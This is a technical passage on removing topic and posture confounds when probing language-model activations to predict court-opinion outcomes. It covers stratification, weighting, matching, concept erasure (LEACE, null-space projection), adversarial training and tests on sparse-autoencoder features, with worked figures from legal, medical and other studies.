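A scheme with 14 issue areas and six postures has 84 strata. A corpus of 1,000 opinions would have an average of about 12 in each, typically four wins and eight losses. Adding the 13 federal appeals courts would make 1,092 strata, more than there are opinions. Real opinions are also spread unevenly across strata. If the win rate is 10%, a stratum of 12 opinions has a 28% chance of containing no wins.

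If the opinions were spread evenly over the 84 strata, comparing only opinions within the same stratum would leave about 2,700 of the 230,400 pairs. Precision would fall only slightly, because the pooled AUC reuses the same 1,000 opinions across its pairs. If all 1,000 were available for testing, the standard deviation of the AUC under chance would rise from 0.019 to 0.020.

But the researcher needs most of the opinions for training. A test set of 200 would have two or three opinions per stratum and about 110 usable pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. A within-stratum AUC of 0.60 would be only two standard errors above chance. Using each fifth of the cases as the test set in turn gives about 550 pairs. The training averages are noisy too, since each comes from nine or ten opinions.

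### Coarser strata, weights, regression and matching

One remedy is to merge strata. Seven issue areas and three postures would make 21 strata with about 48 opinions each. But opinions within a broader stratum differ more in subject, and a probe can use those differences. Where finer codes exist, the researcher can check how well they predict the outcome within the merged strata.

Another option is to balance the classes within each stratum by discarding opinions at random. In the illustrative corpus, this would keep 160 wins and 160 losses for employment and 120 of each for searches, or 560 opinions in total. Duplicating opinions from the smaller class keeps all the data, but all copies of an opinion must stay on the same side of the split. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared both approaches with regression in a study where sex and recruitment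 site were confounds. It tested, for each method, whether the confounds still predicted drinking and whether the brain scans still predicted the confounds. The first check suits court opinions well, since issue and posture codes should predict the outcome no better than chance after balancing.

Weighting uses every opinion but counts some more than others. A common choice is to weight each win by 1/p and each loss by 1/(1 − p), where p is the win rate in the stratum. An employment win then counts 1.67 times and a search win five times. Employment makes up 40% of the total weight among both wins and losses, so the topic gap drops out of the difference in means. The price is a smaller effective sample size:

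effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 360 wins, this is about 273. The loss is much greater when a stratum is lopsided. If claimants win two of 100 opinions, each win has a weight of 50 and can strongly influence the probe.

Regression adjustment predicts each coordinate of the activations from the issue and posture codes and keeps what they do not predict. With separate terms for each issue and each posture, 14 issue areas and six postures require 19 parameters per coordinate instead of 84 averages. The smaller number is enough only if a posture changes the text in the same way for every issue. This is doubtful for law, because the language of motions to suppress belongs almost entirely to criminal cases.

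Neuroscientists often use this method because they face the same problem with brain scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) examines ways to deal with it. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, used regression to remove the effect of name length. It fitted the regression on the training data alone, then subtracted the regression's predictions from both the training and test data.

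Matching pairs each winning opinion with the most similar losing one. The researcher can require the same issue and posture, then choose the opinion closest in year and length. If the opinions aren't coded for issue and posture, text embeddings can find the closest match. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) used embeddings this way to test a method for detecting documents that had been in a model's training data. Replacing random comparison documents with the most similar ones changed the method's AUC by at most 0.06. The AUC of a simpler measure of the activations fell by 0.08 to 0.21, so topic had contributed more to that measure.

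An embedding of a complete opinion also reflects its reasoning and outcome. The losing opinion closest to a winning one may therefore come from a case that was nearly won, and matching the two would remove some of the content the probe should detect. Matching on the statement of facts reduces this problem.

### Case vectors and judge vectors

Legal scholars used demeaning on vectors of court opinions before anyone applied it to the activations of large language models. *Case Vectors* (Ash and Chen, 2018) computed a vector of 200 numbers for each case decided by the US Supreme Court and federal appeals courts from 1887 to 2013. It used Doc2Vec, a model that places documents with similar wording close together. Ash and Chen wanted to find ideological differences between judges, so they first had to remove differences due to court, subject and period.

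For a case i on topic k, decided by court c in year t, they subtracted the average vector of all cases with the same court, topic and year:

centred vector = i − average(c, k, t)

They then averaged the centred vectors of each judge's opinions. For other comparisons, they subtracted averages for fewer variables. Judges still clustered by court after they subtracted topic and year, and opinions still shifted steadily from decade to decade after they subtracted court and topic. The variables they had not subtracted remained clearly visible, as uncontrolled confounds would in a probe's training data.

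After Ash and Chen removed court, topic and year together, the judges did not cluster by political party or law school, but they did cluster by decade of birth. Ash and Chen conclude that the vectors capture differences between generations rather than trends over time. However, the title printed on the birth-decade plot in an earlier version, *Judge Vectors* (2018), mentions only court and topic. If they did not remove year for that plot, the clusters may reflect when each judge was writing.

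The absence of party clusters is weak evidence that the vectors contain no information about party. Ash and Chen judged the clustering by eye from plots that reduce 200 dimensions to two, and a probe might find a direction that the plots don't show. The strata were also coarse, with only seven topics and no control for posture.

*Judge Vectors* also measures how similar the judges' vectors are. The appeals judge closest to Richard Posner is Frank Easterbrook, with a cosine of 0.66, and both are known for using economics in their opinions. The results for the Supreme Court make less sense. Antonin Scalia's vector is close to that of his fellow conservative Clarence Thomas (0.958) but slightly closer to that of the more liberal David Souter (0.967). Ash and Chen suggest this is because the justices wrote too few opinions. Another possible reason is that for this comparison they subtracted the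 averages for topic and year but not for court, so the justices' vectors may share whatever distinguishes Supreme Court opinions from those of lower courts.

### Random assignment of cases to judges

*Motivated reasoning in the field* (Lu and Chen, 2025) relies on how courts assign cases instead of subtracting averages. The study trained classifiers to predict a judge's political party from the text of opinions that the federal appeals courts published from 1891 to 2013. These courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so Democratic and Republican judges in the same court and year should get a similar mix of issues and postures, even in details that no database records.

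Lu and Chen replaced the names of people and places with placeholders and fine-tuned several language models on the first 512 words of each opinion. Their measure of how well the text indicates the party rose towards 0.8 after 1950. When they trained the models on random party labels, it stayed near 0.5, the chance level.

But random assignment does not balance the mix of cases across courts and periods. If 80% of the judges in some court and decade are Republicans, a classifier that recognises the court and decade can be right 80% of the time there without detecting any difference in reasoning. The test with random parties does not rule this out, because Lu and Chen gave both parties an equal probability everywhere, which removes the link between party, court and period. Shuffling the parties only among judges of the same court and year would have preserved that link.

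The classifier may also have recognised individual judges, since Lu and Chen split the opinions at random and do not mention keeping each judge's opinions together. The result near 0.5 with random parties would be reassuring if each judge had the same random party in all their opinions, because a classifier that recognised judges would then have scored above 0.5. The description of the test does not make clear whether the parties were assigned this way.

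Lu and Chen controlled for court, year and issue when they used the classifier's output to compare panels. Opinions from panels with judges of both parties scored 0.032 lower than those from one-party panels. The main results held when they excluded four courts whose assignments may be less random.

Randomly assigning cases to judges reduces confounding by issue and posture only when the label is a property of the judge. It does not make employment and search cases equally likely to succeed, so for the label "the claimant wins", it reduces confounding by the judge but not by issue or posture.

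### Majority and dissent in the same case

When a panel disagrees, a single case produces a majority opinion and a dissent. Both concern the same parties, facts, issue and posture but usually reach opposite conclusions. Comparing them controls for these confounds more closely than any set of codes could. Because the case has only one outcome, the label has to describe the text rather than the case, for example "this opinion favours the claimant".

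Dissents differ from majority opinions in other ways. A dissent often starts with "I respectfully dissent", refers to "the majority" throughout, and leaves out most of the facts because the majority has already stated them. Let s be the average difference between a majority opinion and a dissent that is unrelated to which side they favour, and let q be the share of pairs in which the majority favours the claimant. If c is again the content vector, the average difference between the opinion for the claimant and the opinion against is

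c + (2q − 1)s

If the majority favours the claimant in 36% of the pairs, this is c − 0.28s, and the probe partly detects dissents. Using equal numbers of both kinds of pair removes s from the direction but not from the scores of individual texts, so the researcher should also test the two kinds separately. If the probe ranks 90% of the pairs correctly when the dissent favours the claimant but only 20% when the majority does, it is detecting dissents.

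The two texts also have different authors, who may belong to different political parties or write in different styles. And divided panels are unusual. Lu and Chen's data contain 279,167 majority opinions but only 26,441 dissents, and judges are more likely to dissent when the panel includes judges from both parties. A probe that works on these pairs may not work on the easier cases that panels decide unanimously.

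### Medical queries matched by topic

Researchers can also create pairs by rewriting texts. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues did this in *CG-Probes* (2026) to detect risky messages from cancer patients. They collected 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website and worked with oncologists to define three scales, each from 0 to 2. Medical urgency measures how soon a patient needs treatment, psychological urgency measures distress, and topic sensitivity measures how upsetting the subject is, whatever the tone.

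A query about liver metastases is likely to be more serious than one about parking, so a probe trained on queries and grades could simply learn the topics. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the queries into topic clusters and had a language model rewrite low-risk queries as high-risk ones on the same topic. They then averaged the differences between the embeddings of the two versions:

w = average of (high-risk version − low-risk version)

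Anything both versions share, including the topic, cancels out. The researchers also kept each topic cluster entirely in either the training data or the test data.

For the many high-risk queries without a matched partner, the researchers subtracted the average of the low-risk queries in the same cluster, which stratifies by cluster. If the cluster had no low-risk queries, they subtracted the average of all low-risk queries, which does not control for topic. The next table shows how often they used each comparison and gives two results. The score for agreement with the oncologists is 1 if perfect and 0 at chance, and larger disagreements lower it more.

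| Scale | Matched partner | Same-cluster average | Overall average | Score variance explained by topic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 21% | 0% | 12% | 0.65 |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 41% | 5% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 18% | 82% | 81% | 0.49 |

On the scale without matched pairs, topic explained 81% of the variance in the probe's scores. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that this probe mostly separates clinical queries from administrative ones. The scale grades subject matter by definition, so even a perfect probe for it would vary with topic, and the missing pairs are only part of the reason for the result. The definition is also why the researchers could not create matched pairs. The same applies to a legal label that nearly coincides with an issue.

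The pairs introduced a new confound because patients wrote the low-risk queries and a language model wrote most of the high-risk ones. The researchers used a different model to write the evaluation queries. Changing a query's grade moved the medical urgency score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and the psychological urgency score 6.2 times as far. The agreement figures in the table are better evidence because they come from 90 real queries, but the researchers used the same queries to choose the best embedding model and instructions.

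These probes read the output of embedding models, not the activations inside a model that writes text, and a search query is far shorter than an opinion. An example closer to legal reasoning comes from code, where a small change can reverse the result. Miglani and colleagues made programs fail with small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and their probe distinguished passing from failing versions with an AUC of 0.67. Researchers could test probes on opinions in a similar way by having lawyers change one decisive fact and leave the rest of the text alone.

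### Confounds that nobody coded

Stratification, weighting and regression based on issue and posture codes can miss confounds that nobody coded. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for such confounds in the text. They want to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome when the content of a text influences both. For example, an article's topic may affect both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it.

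They convert each text to an embedding and train an SAE with 128 features, of which 32 are active in each text. A logistic regression then predicts the treatment from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They gradually relax the penalty to admit more features. After each step, they test on held-out texts whether all 128 features predict the treatment significantly better than the selected ones do. If not, they stop and treat the remaining features as independent of the treatment, given the selected ones.

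The selected features define the strata. Each feature has three levels (inactive, weak or strong), and a treated text stays in the analysis only if some untreated text has the same level on every feature. This method is called coarsened exact matching.

Zhong and colleagues used real texts but simulated the treatment and outcome, so they knew the true effect, which was 2. Three of the four settings used newsgroup posts, and the fourth used 62,007 EU legal documents, each of which could have several of five subject labels. Each cell in the table gives the bias of the estimate, the share of confidence intervals that contained the true effect, and the share of treated texts that were matched.

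| Confounder | Bias without adjustment | Topic model | All SAE features | Selected SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.153 | 0.115 / 0% / 2.2% | 0.036 / 91% / 0.3% | 0.031 / 65% / 15.3% |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.047 / 5% / 2.4% | 0.006 / 92% / 0.4% | 0.039 / 70% / 81.6% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.104 / 28% / 2.1% | 0.021 / 95% / 0.3% | 0.027 / 77% / 4.8% |
| Five EU law subjects | 0.286 | 0.034 / 59% / 20.9% | 0.034 / 92% / 0.3% | 0.031 / 91% / 0.4% |

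On the newsgroup posts, both SAE versions had less bias than the topic model. Matching on all the features left almost no texts. Selecting features kept many more, but fewer of the confidence intervals then contained the true effect, and the bias for religion increased.

The selected SAE features' advantage over the topic model depends partly on the cutoff between weak and strong values. With a higher cutoff, the topic model's bias in the three-way newsgroup setting fell from 0.104 to 0.026. Its intervals contained the true effect 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the SAE features.

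The results for EU law, which are the most relevant to court opinions, are mixed. Matching on the selected features reduced the bias by almost 90%, but only 0.4% of the treated texts, at most about 260 documents, could be matched. Matching on the topic model gave about the same bias and kept 21% of the treated texts. The researchers also tried a regression-based method that keeps every text. With SAE features, its bias was still 0.13, and none of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. They suspect that some combinations of subjects had too few treated or untreated texts. Matching reveals such gaps because it drops the texts that fall in them, while regression extrapolates across them.

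Applying the method to probes could also remove the information that the probe is supposed to detect. The label would take the place of the treatment, so the procedure would select the features that best predict who wins. If the SAE had a content feature for the court's reasoning, it would probably be among them, and matching on it would remove that information. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the text existed before the treatment. Judicial opinions don't meet that condition because judges write them after deciding the case.

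A lower court's statement of facts comes closer to meeting that requirement. A researcher could select SAE features from that text, use them to form strata, and then test the probe on the appeals court's opinion. The researcher can also read the features before using them. In the newsgroup simulations, for example, a feature for Bible citations was selected in every run with religion as the confounder. In a legal study, the researcher would have to check whether a selected feature describes the kind of dispute or the strength of the claim, since matching on the strength of the claim would again remove part of what the label measures.

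## Removing topic information from the activations

Splitting 1,000 opinions into 84 strata leaves few pairs to compare. Erasure keeps every opinion but changes the activations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict the issue or the posture from them. The researcher then trains the outcome probe on the changed activations. The main methods are regression, projection and adversarial training.

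### Regressing out the codes

Confound regression is the regression adjustment described earlier as an alternative to demeaning. Let h be an opinion's activation vector, and let z be a list with a 1 for the opinion's own issue and posture and a 0 for all the others. The regression finds the vector a and the matrix B that bring a + Bz as close as possible to h, and the researcher keeps only the remainder:

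h′ = h − (a + Bz)

If z contains only the issue, a + Bz is the average vector for that issue, so the result is the same as demeaning by issue. Unlike demeaning, the regression can also include numerical confounds such as the year or the length of the opinion.

Removing topic by regression requires a topic code for every opinion, including new ones. It is also sensitive to coding errors. If a coder marks a search opinion as employment, the regression subtracts the employment average instead of the search average, which leaves the opinion's activations offset from those of correctly coded search opinions by the difference between the two averages.

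### Projecting out a direction

A projection applies the same change to every vector, so new opinions need no codes. If u is a vector of length 1 that points along the topic gap, the projection removes each opinion's component in that direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

How much of the content vector remains after projecting out the topic gap depends on the angle between them. If they are at right angles, the content vector keeps its full length. If their cosine is 0.5, the remaining part has √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the original length. At a cosine of 0.9, 44% remains, and if the two are parallel, nothing does. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the food and service directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so projecting out the food direction would leave between 76% and 56% of the service direction's length.

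The researcher also has to decide which directions to remove. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property and removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights. It then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats, because other directions often still partly predict the property after one round.

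Many rounds badly damage the activations. *LEACE* (2023) reports that twenty rounds of removing part-of-speech information from BERT took out 360 of its 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each round also shortens the vectors, which eventually shrink to zero.

Part of the problem is that a trained classifier's weights may not point along the difference between the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only that difference, using a single projection. When used to remove gender from word vectors, this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed fewer of the similarities between other words.

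### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every class. The "if" direction has a short proof. For any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all the averages are the same, giving every text the classifier's prediction at that shared average would therefore do at least as well.

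The method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

- h is the opinion's activation vector, and μ is the average vector of the whole corpus.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
- P keeps only the directions that covary with the issue codes after whitening. These are the directions of WΣ, where Σ contains the covariance of each activation coordinate with each code.
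- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula centres and whitens the vector, finds the part that covaries with the issue, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions for the 18 parts of speech and would remove at most 13 for 14 issue areas.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that the usual way of deleting a concept by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs, is a special case of LEACE. The two are equivalent when the activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and whitening lets LEACE preserve more of their variation than a plain projection would. Both methods still remove a content vector that is parallel to the removed direction.

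The guarantee is exact only for the texts used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference left in new data grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of fitting texts. That ratio was about 0.07 in the paper's main experiment, on chest X-rays. It would be about 5 with 4,096 coordinates and 800 training opinions, so a shortage of opinions also makes erasure less accurate. But LEACE needs issue codes, not outcomes, so a researcher could fit it on other opinions from the same courts, such as the 440,000 that Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec coded.

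### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

If a probe's accuracy falls after erasure, the probe may have been relying on the topic, or the content vector may have overlapped with the topic gap, so that the erasure also removed some of the content.

There is also a less obvious reason. Because the win rates in the illustrative corpus are 60% for employment and 20% for searches, the average employment opinion differs from the average search opinion in outcome as well as subject:

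(m_E + 0.6c) − (m_S + 0.2c) = g + 0.4c

Regression and LEACE both remove this whole difference, including the 0.4c. In units of c and ignoring a constant, this leaves search wins at 1, search losses at 0, employment wins at 0.6 and employment losses at −0.4. The two issues now have the same average, but employment wins are closer to search losses than they should be, and pairs of these two are the most common kind.

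Suppose content alone correctly ranks 75% of the pairs within an issue, the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, and a probe can decode the topic without error. These assumptions give the following AUCs.

| Pairs | Share | Best probe on topic and content | Content alone | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same issue | 41.7% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Employment win, search loss | 50.0% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
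| Search win, employment loss | 8.3% | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All | 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The pooled AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.71, barely above the 0.708 from the issue codes, even though no information about outcomes within an issue has been lost. A researcher who saw only the pooled figures could easily mistake the probe for a topic detector.

He and colleagues prove that this distortion is unavoidable whenever the label and the erased property are correlated. If both issues must have the same average score, a linear score that still separates wins from losses must differ on average between the issues among opinions with the same outcome.

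In a test on 19,237 chest X-rays, the label was a collapsed lung and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. The AUC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about the lung remained in a form that a linear probe could not use.

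Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes the differences between images with and without a tube separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without. The linear probe's AUC was then 0.865. In the illustrative corpus, the same method would remove the differences between issues separately among wins and among losses. This would remove g and leave c unchanged if the two are at right angles. The issues would still differ on average, but only because their win rates differ. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the method's advantage appeared only when the two attributes were strongly correlated, and it was not statistically significant across all pairs.

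How much performance falls also depends on the erasure method. In an experiment reported in *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the LEACE method, and to 3.24 with an older method that removes the same linear information less precisely. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A study of court opinions could also use random directions as a control. If removing them lowers a probe's accuracy as much as erasing the issue does, the fall is not evidence that the probe relied on topic.

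### What erasure leaves behind and what it can add

A nonlinear classifier can still detect the topic when the averages are equal. For example, if employment opinions vary more than search opinions along some direction, the classifier can recognise them by their extreme values. In the photographs of faces, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the erased attribute on the data used to fit LEACE, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new data. A small neural network still scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A linear probe for the outcome can make little use of this remaining information, but a nonlinear probe could rely on it.

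*Shielded Representations* tries to remove nonlinear traces by using a neural network's gradients to change each vector. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the removed information without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

An erased property can also return when a classifier is retrained. *LEACE* describes removing gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and then predicting each person's profession. The erasure reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the changed vectors raised it to 0.158. Men and women had the same average vector overall, but they could still differ within a profession. The same problem arises with court opinions, because erasing the issue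 leaves much of the wording that varies with posture, and posture also predicts who wins.

Regression can even add issue information to activations that had none. Suppose the issue had no effect on the activations, so that g is zero. The issue averages would still differ by 0.4c because of the win rates. Subtracting them would put winning employment opinions 0.4c below winning search opinions, so the issue could now be decoded among opinions with the same outcome. He et al. observed something similar with the X-rays. Regressing out the chest tube raised a neural network's AUC for detecting it among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142.

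The regression can also add topic information to SAE features, because many of them are exactly zero in most opinions. Suppose a feature is active in 3% of opinions on each issue, and by chance its average strength is 0.031 for employment and 0.034 for searches. After the regression, opinions without the feature have the value −0.031 if they concern employment and −0.034 if they concern searches. A decision tree that splits between these values can identify the issue of 97% of the opinions and use it to predict the winner, although the original feature contained no information about either.

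Fitting the regression or the eraser on all the opinions causes a different leak, because the test opinions then affect the training data. Suppose half of the opinions are wins and the issue almost completely determines the outcome. Equalising the average activations for each issue across the whole corpus then almost equalises the averages for wins and losses. If training wins lie slightly above training losses in some direction, test wins must lie below test losses. The gap is about four times as large in the test set if that set is a fifth of the corpus. The probe therefore ranks the test opinions in the wrong order, and its AUC falls below 0.5. In a stratum with one win and one loss, as in the earlier example of demeaning, the same mistake raises the AUC instead. Researchers should therefore fit the regression or the eraser on the training cases alone and apply it unchanged to the test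 cases.

### Training an encoder against the topic

Adversarial training changes the network that produces the vectors. An encoder F turns the text x into a vector, a classifier C predicts the label y from it, and a second network D, the adversary, tries to predict the confound k. The adversary learns to reduce its own loss, while the encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

L(C(F(x)), y) − λ·L(D(F(x)), k)

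Here L is the prediction loss and λ sets how much hiding the confound matters. The usual implementation, gradient reversal, trains all three together and flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, used adversarial training to predict the native language of people writing in English. People often write about their own country, so a classifier can label a writer a native Swedish speaker because a post mentions Stockholm. An ordinary classifier trained on about 260,000 Reddit posts by native speakers of ten languages was right 52.5% of the time on new posts from forums about Europe, but only 25.7% on posts from other forums. Hiding the 20 words most typical of each language's speakers reduced accuracy on the Europe forums to 32.8%.

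Kumar and colleagues scored each text by how strongly its words were associated with each language, and used those scores to represent the topic they wanted to hide. They alternated between training the adversary and training the encoder to defeat it. The encoder always succeeded, but a retrained adversary could recover the topic because the encoder had only stored the same information in a different way. They therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and trained the encoder against a randomly chosen one at each step.

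| Accuracy | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Several adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On essays from an English test, the new method improved accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lost almost none on familiar ones. On Reddit, it did worse than the ordinary classifier even on the other forums, where relying less on topic should have helped. This may be because people mention their country whatever the forum, so a classifier that ignores such words loses a useful clue. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the method beat other ways of removing topic, which is true but a weaker result than beating the ordinary classifier.

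*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied gradient reversal to court judgments. The court decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The input was the statement of facts from about 11,000 cases. In one dataset, 2,608 of the 3,549 training cases without a violation were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on procedural or other grounds without examining the merits. The facts in those cases nearly always opened with a standard sentence about the applicant and their lawyer. In other judgments, this sentence appears in a different section. As a result, 68% of the cases without a violation contained the word "represented", compared with 17% of those with one. The cases without a violation were also shorter, and their paragraph numbers started lower.

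To find such words, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict the outcome, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. An expert on the court then decided which words were legally irrelevant. Her list for predicting any violation included "represented", "lawyer", "national" and "summarised". The researchers deleted the paragraph numbers and trained adversaries to predict the listed words, the length of the text and the state the applicant had sued.

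They also measured whether the model relied on the passages that an expert considered relevant. They ranked the paragraphs by their influence on the prediction, selected as many of the top paragraphs as the expert had marked, and calculated what percentage of those she had marked. The next table shows two of their four tasks. In the second, the model's input also included the articles of the Convention that the applicant had invoked, so it had less need to infer the issue from the text.

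| | Any violation: F1 | Agreement with expert | Articles violated, given those invoked: F1 | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | – | 28.2% | – | 36.7% |
| Original model | 81.2 | 29.7% | 68.2 | 41.4% |
| Without paragraph numbers | 82.7 | 31.5% | 67.3 | 41.9% |
| With all the adversaries | 81.5 | 34.5% | 69.3 | 44.9% |

The original model's F1 fell to 51.2 on test cases without paragraph numbers, so it had depended heavily on them. A model retrained without the numbers predicted slightly better than the original had. The adversaries raised agreement with the expert by three percentage points on both tasks, with little effect on prediction. These gains are small and come from only 25 and 50 annotated cases, and the second gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Most of the influential paragraphs were still not those the expert had marked.

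The list of irrelevant words depends on one expert's judgment. It included "investigation" for three of the tasks, but a state can violate the right to life by failing to investigate a death properly. Training the encoder to discard information about that word could remove content along with the confound.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, and Santosh and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT, so both studies predate the models that researchers probe today. Training an encoder in this way shows that some network can predict the outcome while hiding the topic, but it changes the activations that a probe is supposed to describe. LEACE and *Shielded Representations* suit probing better because they leave the language model fixed and change only its output vectors.

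### Erasing legal concepts

Erasure can also test whether a model relies on the right information. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, erased legal concepts instead of confounds. They used the same version of BERT as Santosh and colleagues, which was trained on legal text, and fine-tuned it on human-rights cases. For each article of the Convention, the model predicted whether the applicant had invoked it and whether the court had found a violation. Legal experts had annotated some of the cases with seven types of argument and 20 factors in legal reasoning. The researchers removed each of these 27 concepts in turn from the model's last layer, using a linear method related to null-space projection, and measured how its predictions changed.

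None of the changes was statistically significant. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because many of the concepts left little to erase. For 12 of the 27, the concept classifier had an F1 of zero on the test cases before the erasure, meaning it correctly identified no cases with the concept. Erasure significantly changed the classifier's predictions for only about half of the concepts. The accuracies for the 20 reasoning factors are all consistent with a test set of 32 cases, which is so small that even a substantial effect could fail to reach significance.

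The model was also poor at predicting when a claim would fail, so it had little of that ability to lose. Of the 842 invoked articles for which the court found no violation, it correctly identified 87 and labelled 580 as not invoked. It was good at recognising which articles a case did not concern, which is close to recognising the topic.

The largest reported fall in F1, 0.26, may be due to a difference in cases rather than to erasure. F1 for failed claims was 0.39 before any erasure and 0.13 after the removal of five of the seven argument types. But the 0.39 appears to come from cases annotated with reasoning factors, while the 0.13 comes from cases annotated with arguments. The near-identical results for different argument types also suggest that the cases differed, rather than that each concept mattered equally. When the researchers erased the reasoning factors, F1 for failed claims stayed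 between 0.37 and 0.43.

If erasing the issue from the activations leaves a probe's accuracy unchanged, the probe may not depend on the issue, or the eraser may have failed to remove it. A researcher can tell these apart by training a new classifier to predict the issue from the erased activations of held-out cases. If a linear classifier could identify the issue before the erasure and is close to chance afterwards, the unchanged accuracy is evidence that a linear probe did not need information about the issue.

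## Reading the texts that activate each feature

Erasing the issue from the activations can show that a probe does not need it, but not what the probe uses instead. When a readout uses a few SAE features, an analyst can read the passages that activate each one. The findings depend on which features and passages the analyst chooses, so both choices need rules that someone else could follow.

### Ranking the features

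The analyst ranks features by within-stratum AUC, which compares only texts with the same issue and posture. The AUC is computed on the training cases, and the test cases are not used until the list of features is final. A feature with an AUC of 0.3 is as informative as one with an AUC of 0.7, but it predicts losses instead of wins.

Most SAE features are inactive in most texts, which keeps their AUCs close to 0.5. If a feature is active in a share a of the winning texts and a share b of the losing ones, and its strength adds no further information, then

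AUC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

A feature that is active in 10% of the wins and in no losses has an AUC of only 0.55, even though the claimant wins every case in which it is active. It therefore helps to record the claimant's win rate when the feature is active and compare it with the win rate in the same stratum.

An SAE with 65,536 features will also produce some impressive results by chance. If no feature had any relation to the outcome, about 66 would still have a p-value below 0.001. An analyst who found 150 features below that level should suspect that over 40% of them are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts all those up to the last one that satisfies

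p(k) ≤ k·q/m

where k is the position in the list, m is the number of features tested and q is the share of false discoveries that the analyst will tolerate. With q = 0.1, a cutoff of 0.001 is acceptable only if at least 656 features pass it. Leaving out features that are active in fewer than ten cases, for example, makes m smaller without introducing bias, because that choice does not depend on the outcomes.

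The p-values should come from shuffling the outcomes among the cases in each stratum, but 999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.001. Instead of running a million shuffles, the analyst can record the AUC farthest from 0.5 among all features in each shuffle, and keep only the features whose real AUC is farther from 0.5 than 95% of these. First dividing each AUC's distance from 0.5 by its standard error prevents the most active features from determining the threshold for the rest.

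SAE features are often correlated, and the usual guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not cover every kind of correlation. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-BH, a variant that remains valid however the features depend on each other and lets researchers stop at any sample size. Khera applies it to tests that remove a feature from the activations, but researchers could also use it with AUCs.

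Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, creates a "knockoff" for each feature, an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier receives all the features and knockoffs, and the statistic W is the size of a feature's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a feature that adds no information about the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 features as predictors of sentiment.

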